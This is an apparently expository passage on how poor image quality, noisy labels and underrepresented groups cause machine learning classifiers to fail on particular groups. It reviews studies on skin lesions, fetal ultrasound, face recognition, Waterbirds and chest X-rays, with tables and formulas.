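In the extreme case, an input carries no information about the label. If the task has two equally common classes, any answer to such an input is wrong half of the time. So if a share $q$ of a group's inputs is uninformative, no model can have an error rate below $q/2$ on the group, even if it is perfect on the rest. If 20% of the images are unreadable, the minimum error rate is 10%. With $K$ equally common classes, the minimum is $q(1-1/K)$, which is 17.5% for eight classes and the same $q$.

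The error floor for unreadable images is lower when the classes are unbalanced. If only a tenth of the patients with unreadable images are sick, a model can call them all healthy and be wrong on a tenth of them, but it then misses every sick patient in that group. Poor image quality can also predict the label. If staff photograph the sickest patients in a hurry, blur becomes correlated with disease, and a model can get below the floor by relying on that spurious correlation.

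### Poor inputs in training, at test time, or both

The floor depends only on the inputs that the model has to classify. Poor training inputs do a different kind of damage.

| Where the poor inputs are | Higher floor on test error? | Other damage | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | No | The model learns from less detail, and from images unlike those it will meet | Adding sharp training images |
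| Test time only | Yes | The images differ from those the model learned from | Better images in use, or similar poor images in training |
| Both | Yes | The signal is faint, so learning it takes more examples | Better images in both, and to some extent denoising |

*A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (Chen and Chung, 2025) measured how much poor training images reduce a classifier's accuracy. The dataset was 60,000 computer-generated pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Chen and Chung degraded the training pictures, retrained a small convolutional network from scratch each time, and tested it on undegraded pictures. The network trained on clean data classified 88.5% of the test pictures correctly.

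When every training picture was degraded, accuracy depended heavily on the type of defect. Accuracy was 84.0% with the brightness halved and 82.8% with it doubled. Shrinking the pictures to 17 × 17 pixels and enlarging them again gave 83.4%, but shrinking them to 4 × 4 gave 32.1%. Replacing each pixel with the average of a 5 × 5 block around it cut accuracy to 54.7%.

Lost detail explains only part of this. Training on pictures shrunk to 12 × 12 and enlarged again still gave 79.4%, while training on 12 × 12 thumbnails pasted onto a black canvas gave 31.0%, even though both versions keep about the same amount of detail. The second probably did much worse because a network that has only seen small objects surrounded by black is badly prepared for pictures that fill the frame.

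Chen and Chung also degraded only some of the training pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Share degraded | Brightness tripled | Gaussian blur (7 × 7) | Shrunk to 7 × 7 | Thumbnail on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 88.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| 12% | 87.0 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| 25% | 83.0 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| 50% | 78.4 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| 75% | 65.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 50.5 |
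| 100% | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 31.0 |

Chen and Chung conclude that accuracy stays above 80% for most defects while fewer than a quarter of the pictures are degraded, and then typically falls rapidly. Their results only weakly support a threshold at one quarter. An accuracy of 80% is already 8.5 points below the baseline, and the network still reached 82.4% with half of the pictures blurred. For blur, the steep drop comes only when the blurred share rises from three quarters to all of the pictures. Some of the figures are also erratic. Doubling the brightness of three quarters of the pictures gave an accuracy of 71.0%, while doubling it for all of them gave 82.8%.

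These shares are of the whole dataset. If the degraded quarter consists of all the images from one clinic, that clinic's patients are closer to the bottom row of the table, though the model may still learn something from the other images that applies to them.

### A poor image can be better than none

Discarding poor training images may still be a mistake. In *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026) considered a medical centre that has few sharp images of its own but can get small ones from elsewhere. Using skin-lesion images from six centres, they trained models on a tenth of one centre's images at 224 × 224 pixels, with or without all the other centres' images at 56 × 56, a sixteenth of the pixels. They tested the models on sharp images from the first centre and measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers for each disease, averaged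 over the diseases.

| Training data | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 0.339 | 0.326 |
| Plus small images | 0.566 | 0.484 |
| Plus small images, strongly blurred before shrinking | 0.561 | 0.480 |
| Plus small images, with strong Gaussian noise added before shrinking | 0.550 | 0.470 |

The comparison is between adding poor images and adding none, so much of the gain may come from having more examples, including examples of rare diseases. It doesn't show that small images are as good as sharp ones. In a separate test on everyday photographs, Frehr and colleagues checked whether small images helped only by reducing overfitting. They trained models on sharp images alone with twelve strengths of weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, and none of these models matched the best result with small images added.

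Their theory suggests why a model can still learn a lot from a degraded example. An example changes the trained model most when its loss varies widely across models fitted to the rest of the data, and the loss on a coarse version of an image can vary nearly as much as the loss on the original. In a small simulation with two classes of photographs, they removed the three finest bands of detail from an image. The original shifted the distribution of trained parameters only 13% more than the coarse version did.

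When the centre had more of its own sharp images, the vision transformer's gains levelled off or reversed as Frehr and colleagues added more small images. The decline largely disappeared when the other centres supplied full-size images, and it didn't occur when small and sharp images came from the same source. The decline therefore seems to come from combining low resolution with differences between centres, which a hospital would usually face if it borrowed images. When 10% of the photographs were sharp, gradually reducing the weight of the small ones during training raised the transformer's accuracy from 69.2% to 73.4%.

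### Why denoising can help without adding information

When training and test inputs are equally poor, there is no mismatch between them, but a model with limited data still does worse than the Bayes error. Turgeman and Tirer calculate by how much in a simple case. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier assigns each new point to the nearer of two centres, which it estimates from $N$ examples per class. Its error is approximately

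$$\mathcal{Q}\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d}{2S} + 1\right) + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

where $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise and $\mathcal{Q}(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. As $N$ grows, the error falls towards $\mathcal{Q}(\sqrt{S})$, the Bayes error.

With $\sqrt{S} = 0.75$, 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples per class, the formula gives an error of 26.0%, while the Bayes error is 22.7%. If a processing step discards half of the dimensions but keeps the whole difference between the centres, the error falls to 24.5%. The step adds no information, but it removes noise that made the estimates of the centres less accurate.

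Turgeman and Tirer found the same pattern with real networks. They added equal noise to training and test photographs, then trained one network on the noisy pictures and another on denoised versions. Denoising reduced the error, most of all at intermediate training-set sizes. So if cleaning a group's images reduces its error, the images still contained usable information that the model wasn't using. If the error doesn't fall, the information may be gone, or the cleaning method may be poor.

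### How poor quality turns into a group failure

Low-quality inputs most simply cause systematic failure when they are more common in one group than another. If 30% of the images are unreadable in one group and 5% in another, the lowest possible error rates in a balanced two-class task are 15% and 2.5%, even with perfect labels and equal numbers of examples. Lighting can create such a difference in quality between faces, and text-recognition software can create one between kinds of scanned page. The review *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) describes the effect of the mother's body mass index on fetal ultrasound image quality as well documented.

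A developer who compares only demographic groups can misread this kind of gap. *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound* (Elgebaly, Fournel and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that estimate fetal weight. The subgroups with high errors had both extreme pixel spacing (the physical distance that one pixel covers) and extreme intervals between scan and delivery. Pixel spacing is a property of the image but the interval is not, and inspecting the subgroups was not enough to separate their effects. Elgebaly and colleagues warn that fairness studies may attribute such effects to demographics.

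A model can also fail differently on different groups when their images are equally poor. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested this with computer-generated faces, so that they could degrade every face in exactly the same way. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution, one at a time. In each of 256 repetitions, they searched a gallery of 167 faces for 167 people, 83 of whom were in it. The recognition model, ArcFace, was already trained, so only the test images were degraded. The system reported a match whenever the similarity between two faces passed a fixed threshold.

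False negatives, where the system misses a person who is in the gallery, became more common as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. The gaps between groups also widened, with Asian and Black women generally having the highest rates. False positives, where the system matches the wrong person, were most common near the original quality. Black people, and Black women in particular, tended to have the highest rates, but the gaps between groups narrowed as the images got worse.

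The fixed threshold can explain both trends. Degradation lowers the similarity scores of all pairs of faces, so fewer pairs pass the threshold, whether or not they show the same person. The narrowing gap in false positives therefore doesn't show that the system treats groups more fairly, since a system that reported no matches would have a false positive rate of zero for every group. Very low contrast or high brightness could still produce many false positives. Overall, false negatives were more common, with a peak rate about 20 times that of false positives.

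Because every group received the same degradation, unequal image quality can't explain the widening gap. The experiment doesn't show whether blur destroys more identifying detail in some faces or whether ArcFace had learned less robust features for them. The generated faces add uncertainty, because only about 5% were Black and software assigned the race and gender labels. If the generator produced less varied faces for some groups, those faces would be easier to confuse for reasons unrelated to real people. Cuellar and colleagues also ran the system on images in which it could not detect a face, which may have raised the error rates.

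### Skin images that every model got wrong

When images haven't been blurred deliberately, researchers have to work out afterwards whether quality caused the errors. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) tried this on ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up skin images in eight diagnostic classes. They trained 25 models, using five network architectures on five splits of the data, with every image held out in at least one split. The models all misclassified the same 823 images.

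To test whether chance could produce so much overlap, the team randomly shuffled each model's errors among the images, keeping the number of errors per model fixed, and counted the images that all models now got wrong. In 100,000 shuffles, the count was usually between 0 and 3. That is about what one would expect, since if five models each misclassify a random 15% of 25,000 images, all five should miss about two of the same images.

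The test rules out only the possibility that every image is equally likely to be misclassified. Wrong labels would produce shared errors, and so would rare diseases. If five models each misclassify a random 60% of 1,000 images of a rare disease, all five will misclassify about 78 of the same images. Cino and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data and similar architectures could also cause shared errors.

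They therefore asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the difficult images and 80 control images that all models had classified correctly. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' majority diagnosis matches the label | 29.6% | 66.2% |
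| Agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the experts (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

The experts hadn't learned from the models' training data, so their trouble with the same images suggests that something about the images caused the errors. The rarity of some diagnoses can't alone explain the experts' lower accuracy on difficult images, because it also appears within single diagnoses. The experts recognised 9 of 10 melanomas among the control images but 31 of 58 among the difficult ones. For ordinary moles, the figures were 7 of 10 and 7 of 26.

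The evidence is thin for the abstract's claim that image quality is "a primary driver" of these failures. The experts flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 were difficult images, they would make up less than a tenth of that group. The accuracy of 29.6% corresponds to 45 correct diagnoses on the 152 difficult images that had a usable majority diagnosis. If the experts had misdiagnosed all 18 poor images, and sharper photographs had corrected every mistake, accuracy would have risen to 41%, still far below 66%. One caption describes the poor images as excluded from the analysis. If they were, they contributed nothing to the drop.

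The experts' task was diagnosis, so they may not have flagged milder defects. But an automatic blur score didn't provide stronger evidence. A threshold strict enough to catch 15 of the 18 flagged images also rejected 37% of the good ones. The paper's conclusion, which is more cautious than its abstract, is that quality "partially explained" the difficulty and that the reason for the shared errors remains open.

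Wrong labels are not a convincing alternative explanation, at least for the images Cino and colleagues could check. They traced the source of the label for 254 of the 823 difficult images, and microscopic examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. They could not trace the other 569.

The remaining possibility is that many of these lesions look like something else. The experts agreed with one another more than with the labels, whereas uninformative or blurred images would more likely have led them to different guesses. These cases are not truly ambiguous, because the tissue settles the diagnosis. But if a sharp photograph of the skin's surface doesn't reveal the answer, a classifier faces the same kind of minimum error rate as with a blurred one. A better camera may not lower that rate, but a tissue sample would.

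### When a bad image produces a bad label

Most of the skin labels came from tissue samples, so blur in the photographs could not make those labels wrong. When annotators see only the image, poor image quality can cause labelling errors, as when volunteers missed objects in murky underwater pictures.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) turns this process into a benchmark called CILN. The method takes an example with a known label, corrupts the input by a chosen amount, and has several trained models classify the result. It then picks one model at random and records its answer as the label. The benchmark has 90 settings, covering small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and census records (Adult).

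The wrong class a model predicts depends on how the image is degraded. As contrast falls, a dog loses the texture of its fur and becomes a silhouette that could be a cat. Speckles fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it resembles an 8. Models also misclassify images from many different classes as the same few classes. They label all sorts of photographs "frog" under severe noise, and often "cat" under blur. In one setting with moderate noise, only 24% of the images that the model classified as frogs were frogs.

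The raw error rate overstates how many errors mild corruption caused. With light frost on the photographs, 10.1% of the models' labels were wrong, but this fell to 2.8% when Islam and colleagues kept only photographs that all the models had classified correctly before the corruption. With moderate noise, the same restriction lowered the error rate only from 49.2% to 44.7%, so the noise caused most of those errors.

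They then trained new networks on these labels, paired with either the original or the corrupted photographs, and tested them on clean photographs with correct labels. For comparison, they used an older benchmark, PL-IDN, in which imperfect models label clean photographs. Co-Teaching is a defence against label noise in which two networks train each other on the examples with the smallest losses. All figures are percentages.

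| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy, corrupted photographs | Co-Teaching, clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models (PL-IDN) | 47.8 | 63.3 | – | 65.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 51.4 | 42.8 |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 44.9 |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 27.1 |
| Moderate glass blur | 64.6 | 41.2 | 47.8 | 21.4 |

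Co-Teaching helps slightly on the older benchmark but hurts considerably on the CILN settings. It relies on wrong labels having a higher loss than correct ones. But a wrong label that fits the damaged picture is easy to learn, and when one class has many wrong labels, they reinforce one another. The method can then keep wrong labels and discard correct ones.

The two columns for ordinary training compare damaged training images with clean versions that keep the same labels. With glass blur, switching to the clean images lowers accuracy from 47.8% to 41.2%. This is probably because some labels suit the blurred image but not the clean one. "Frog" is a reasonable label for a smeared green picture, and a network trained on that picture may make the mistake only on other smeared pictures. If the clean image clearly shows a bird, the same label trains the network to classify clear pictures of birds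 as frogs. With severe loss of contrast, the clean images improve accuracy, so the effect depends on the type of corruption.

The labels in CILN come from models, and Islam and colleagues note that a different set of models might favour different classes. Mild corruptions produced labels whose uncertainty resembled that of human annotators. However, the human annotators labelled uncorrupted photographs, so their labels are little evidence of how people would label badly damaged ones.

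The census records show how the same process could create group-dependent label noise. In one setting, values are more likely to be missing for one recorded sex than the other. Missing values in these data often push the labelling models towards the majority class, people on lower incomes. The group with more missing values could then have more of its high earners labelled as low earners, the same one-sided error that annotators make when they miss sick patients.

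## Groups with too few training examples

A model can fail on a group because the training set contains too few examples of it, even if every label is correct and every image is sharp. The training set may have too few examples of a class, a group or a combination of the two. The Waterbirds dataset, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, has all three shortages. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes how the dataset was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gives the number of training images of each kind.

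| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Waterbirds are the less common class, at 23% of the images, and water is the less common background, at 26%. The least common combination is a waterbird on land, with only 56 images (1.2%). How rare this combination is cannot be determined from the class and background totals alone. With the same totals, 825 images could have shown waterbirds on land, and the background would then have been no help in predicting the type of bird.

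### A small group counts for little in the average

Training minimises the average loss, so it can lead to changes that badly harm a small group. Suppose two groups make up 98% and 2% of the data, and a change to the model cuts the large group's error by 0.5 percentage points but raises the small group's by 20 points. The average error still falls, by $0.98 \times 0.5 - 0.02 \times 20 = 0.09$ points. The small group's error would have to rise by more than 24.5 points before the average got worse.

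This trade-off arises only if the model can't get both groups right, and a large network usually can, at least on the training set. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The trade-off appeared when they restrained the network with very strong weight decay or early stopping. They also tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. The groups here are the four combinations of bird and background, and all figures are percentages.

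| Training method | Worst group, training accuracy | Worst group, test accuracy | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| Standard, strong weight decay | 35.7 | 21.3 | 95.7 |
| Standard, stopped early | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.8 |
| Group DRO | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| Group DRO, strong weight decay | 97.5 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.2 |

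With regularization such as early stopping, standard training produced models with low accuracy on the worst group, even on the training images, and this barely lowered average accuracy. Early stopping is also a common defence against wrong labels, so a developer who uses it against label noise may severely reduce accuracy on a small group whose labels were all correct.

In the first row, the network classified every training image correctly but still misclassified 40% of the worst group's test images, so a trade-off between groups in the average training loss can't explain the failure. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, group DRO without extra regularization did no better than standard training, and both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. When the training loss is close to zero for every group, changing the groups' weights makes little difference.

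### Estimating a group's own rule

Anything a model learns from a handful of examples depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the sample. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work this out for a simple case, in which a linear model predicts a number from $d$ features. Two groups share the same coefficients, but each has its own baseline. The expected squared error on group $g$ is

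$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right)$$

where $v$ is the noise that no model can predict, $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total number. The term $1/n_g$ is the cost of estimating the group's baseline, for which only its own examples help. The last term, of the order of $d/n$, is the cost of estimating the shared coefficients, for which every example helps. With 10 examples from the group, the uncertain baseline adds 10% to the error, and with 1,000 it adds 0.1%.

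Rolf and colleagues generalise this to a law for how a group's loss depends on the make-up of the training set:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Only the group's own examples can reduce the first term of the loss, while examples from any group can reduce the second. The first term's size depends on $\sigma_g$, and the exponent $p$ determines how fast it shrinks. At $p = 0.5$, four times as many examples from the group halve it. The constant $\delta_g$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, including the Bayes error. If developers train a separate model for each group, examples from other groups don't help, so $\tau_g = 0$. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model ignores it, $\sigma_g = 0$ and the group's share of the data doesn't matter.

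The fitted law differed widely across five datasets. In one, the task was to tell whether a pictured animal or vehicle moves by air or by land. Ten times as many animal pictures cut the first term for animals to about a third ($p = 0.47$), and the second term was practically zero, so vehicle pictures were no substitute. In the Adult census records, ten times as many women cut the first term for women by only 4% ($p = 0.018$). In a skin-lesion dataset, images of older patients seemed to help the model with younger patients, but the reverse was not true.

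The law also implies that small groups should make up a larger share of the training data than of the population, even if the developer cares only about overall accuracy. If group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population, its best share of the training set is proportional to $(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$. With equal $\sigma_g$ and $p = 0.5$, a group with 10% of the population should get about 19% of the training examples, because the first examples of a group reduce its loss the most. In the experiments, overall loss rose sharply when one group was almost absent from the training set, but changed little when both groups had moderate shares. Reweighting the groups also helped most at the extremes, though less than a better mix of data did.

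The law is less reliable for planning a training set. In one test, Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the law, and used it to choose the mix for a training set of 40,000. Over ten such draws, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

### Subtypes that appear once

Even when a group has enough examples to estimate an average, some of its subtypes may have only one example each. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles and in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. Feldman assumes that a model often can't classify a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on an example from it, so when the training set contains only one, the model has to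 memorise that example's label.

Feldman defines memorisation as the difference that an example makes to its own prediction:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ with example } i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ without it}]$$

where $h$ is the trained model and the probability is over the randomness of training. A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because the other bees are enough to classify it. An odd one may score near 1.

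Memorising a single example improves accuracy if its subpopulation is common enough to turn up again, which means a frequency of around $1/n$ for a training set of $n$ examples. It barely helps if the example is an outlier. No algorithm can distinguish these cases from one example, so the best strategy is to memorise both. Feldman calculates how much the error rate rises without memorisation when the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, failing to fit these examples raises the error rate from about 15% to about 22%.

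Those figures come from an abstract model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real datasets. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared networks that had trained on a given image with those that hadn't.

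About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but it means that these unusual images improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though some had wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which got a boost this large from only one training image.

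CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Removing the training images that strongly influenced predictions on particular test images, at most 1,015 of 50,000, cut test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images paired with them. Some of this is an artefact, because the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one session. However, over 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

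Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found the same pattern in text. In film reviews, an average of 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorised tenth of negative sentences. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples hurt test accuracy more than removing random examples did.

A more direct test is to prevent memorisation and see which classes lose accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an extra random label and penalised the network for encoding enough detail to recall it. The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on the full ImageNet, and it helped substantially when they added wrong labels. It didn't help on small subsets of ImageNet, and it made results worse on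 CIFAR-100. When they used a version of ImageNet in which many classes had very few examples, the network could no longer predict those classes.

The remedy for one data defect can make another worse. Limiting memorisation helps keep wrong labels out of the model, but memorisation may also be the only way to learn a rare disease from one or two cases. Privacy-preserving training creates the same conflict because it limits the effect of any single example. According to *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), the examples at risk are the atypical ones, which do not necessarily belong to small groups. Fifty nearly identical images from a rare scanner may need no memorisation, while a large group may contain hundreds of one-off cases.

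### A shortcut that is right 95% of the time

Having only 56 waterbirds on land also helps make the background a good predictor of the label. A rule that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Once the network has learned this rule, the 240 exceptions produce most of the remaining loss, and the network can fit them one at a time without learning much about birds.

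In the test set, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, because each background has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds (*ExMap*, 2024). Kumar trained one network in the standard way and another on batches in which the four combinations of bird and background appeared equally often.

| Test accuracy (%) | Training images | Standard | Balanced combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
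| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8 | 89.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3 | 85.8 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6 | 91.9 |
| Whole test set | | 85.8 | 92.3 |

If the test set had the same mix of groups as the training set, the standard network's average accuracy would be 97.0%, which would hide the problem.

With balancing, the second network saw the same 56 images of waterbirds on land more often, and its accuracy on such images rose by 28.5 points. So those 56 images contained enough information, at least for a network pretrained on ImageNet, but standard training had made poor use of it. Kumar reports a single run on one dataset, but Sagawa and colleagues got almost the same results with group DRO, 84.6% and 86.0%.

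Kumar also blurred the training images heavily. The standard network changed its prediction for about 70% of the images in the two scarce combinations, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the common ones. Kumar takes this as a sign that the network had memorised the scarce images individually. Another possible explanation is that heavy blur hides the bird but leaves the colours of the background, so a network that uses both would then rely on the background alone.

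It matters which of the three shortages the developer corrects. The next table shows how often the background-only rule would be right on the training data after different kinds of balancing.

| What the developer equalises | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% |
| The two kinds of bird | 95.0% |
| The two backgrounds | 91.8% |
| The four combinations | 50.0% |

Training on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds doesn't weaken the shortcut of identifying the bird from its background, and using equal numbers of land and water backgrounds barely weakens it. The shortcut becomes useless only when all four combinations of bird and background are equally common.

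Training on a subset with better group proportions can still give poor results if the images are difficult. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained models on small subsets of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% with random subsets and 63.7% with subsets that had more of the scarce combinations of bird and background. With the same number of images from each combination as in those improved subsets, choosing difficult images lowered accuracy to 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

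### When a group's share makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how often a rare group with many errors needs more examples. They used four datasets, each with a yes-or-no task: coloured handwritten digits (is the digit even?), MIMIC chest X-rays (is there fluid around the lungs?), HAM10000 skin images (is the lesion malignant?) and online comments (is the comment toxic?).

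For each attribute, such as sex or X-ray view, the researchers divided the data into two groups and built eleven training sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They started with a model trained on a random sample of the dataset and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each of the eleven sets. Three starting models and three random splits of the data gave nine runs for each share.

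A straight line was fitted to each group's balanced accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning examples. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy on a group is about 10 percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning examples come from that group than when none do. On the three real datasets, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. Here is a selection, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

| Data | Groups | Slope, whole network fine-tuned | Slope, last layer only |
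|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation or none | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin images | Lesion on trunk or limbs | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Age under or over 60 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.003 | −0.002 |

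The X-ray model diagnosed women about equally well whether the fine-tuning set contained only women or no women. If a hospital found that a model like this made more errors on women, replacing images of men with images of women would probably help little.

Alloula and colleagues then checked three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others: the group was rare in the initial training data, the initial model did badly on it, or it has an uneven mix of labels. Rarity had no significant correlation with sensitivity in any of the three real datasets. Initial accuracy had a significant correlation in two of them, the X-rays (0.52) and the comments (0.93), and class imbalance in one, the comments (−0.95). With between 10 and 22 groups per dataset, the tests could easily have missed weaker relationships.

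The design probably understates the importance of scarcity. The starting model had already trained on a random sample that included both groups, so it had seen examples of a group even when that group's share in fine-tuning was 0%. When the team trained models from scratch, loss changed up to ten times as steeply as when they retrained only the last layer. They also found slopes about twice as steep near the ends of the range, where one group was nearly absent, which fits the law of Rolf and colleagues. Because the size of the training set was fixed, every added example replaced one from the other group, so the experiment measures the value of a larger share. That value can be zero even if more data of any kind would help.

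The team also tried to fit that law, but found the estimates very unstable. For women and men in the X-rays, there was no clear trend for the law to describe.

### How differently the model represents two groups

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group differently from the rest, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, which the last layer classifies. If sick women and sick men have similar representations, a rule learned from men also works for women, but the model needs examples of both frontal and side X-rays if their representations differ for the same disease.

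In the coloured-digit data, red and green digits were equally common and had the same mix of even and odd numbers. The same was true of low digits (below 5) and high digits (5 and up). Colour is irrelevant to whether a number is even, and the network represented red and green digits similarly. The separation between low and high digits was about twice as large as that between red and green. As the hypothesis predicts, when the network had fine-tuned only on red digits, it did about as well on green ones, but when it had fine-tuned only on low digits, its accuracy on high ones dropped sharply.

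Latent separation differs from subgroup separability. Jones and colleagues found that a patient's sex can be identified almost perfectly from MIMIC X-rays. Yet the share of women in the training data made almost no difference to how well the model detected fluid. The model seems to use much the same signs of fluid for men and women.

A theorem supports part of the hypothesis. Take two classifiers that use the same fixed representations and that were trained on datasets differing only in the groups' shares. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the two groups' representations among examples with the same label. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, so 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they don't overlap. Then for either group $a$,

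$$|A'_a - A''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |A' - A''|$$

where $A'$ and $A''$ are the two classifiers' overall balanced accuracies and $A'_a$ and $A''_a$ their balanced accuracies on the group. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and overall accuracy differs by 0.01, accuracy on the group can differ by at most 0.07.

This holds because a classifier gets an example right when the example's representation falls in the region that the classifier assigns to the true label. Within each label, the probability of falling in any region differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between one group and everyone with that label. The two classifiers' accuracies on the group therefore differ by at most the difference in their overall accuracy plus $2\varepsilon$, one $\varepsilon$ from each classifier.

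The theorem guarantees that shares matter little when separation is small, but it guarantees nothing when separation is large. It also assumes fixed representations, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning the whole network. Alloula and colleagues measure the distance for each number in the representation separately and take the mean. Two groups can match on every number and still differ in which values occur together, so a small measured distance doesn't prove that $\varepsilon$ is small. The measured distance can also be too large. In the skin images, where there were few examples, even random groups appeared to be separated by more than 0.25, which makes the bound useless.

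The evidence for the rest of the hypothesis is correlational. Groups that were more separated in the starting model tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training data, with correlation coefficients from 0.33 to 0.93 for networks that were fully fine-tuned or trained from scratch. There were exceptions, such as skin lesions on the trunk and on the limbs, which were no more separated than random groups but were still sensitive to their share, with a slope of 0.082.

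The team also tried to show that separation causes the sensitivity. They penalised separation during the initial training on X-rays, which reduced it by 13% and lowered the accuracy slope from 0.010 to zero. But the slope was small to begin with, and overall accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.737. A less accurate model may also improve less from a particular group's examples.

The hypothesis worked well as a practical guide for two radiology foundation models. Before fine-tuning, groups defined by imaging procedure and X-ray view were the most separated, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the training data by procedure or view then raised mean accuracy on the groups by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

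### Balancing the right groups

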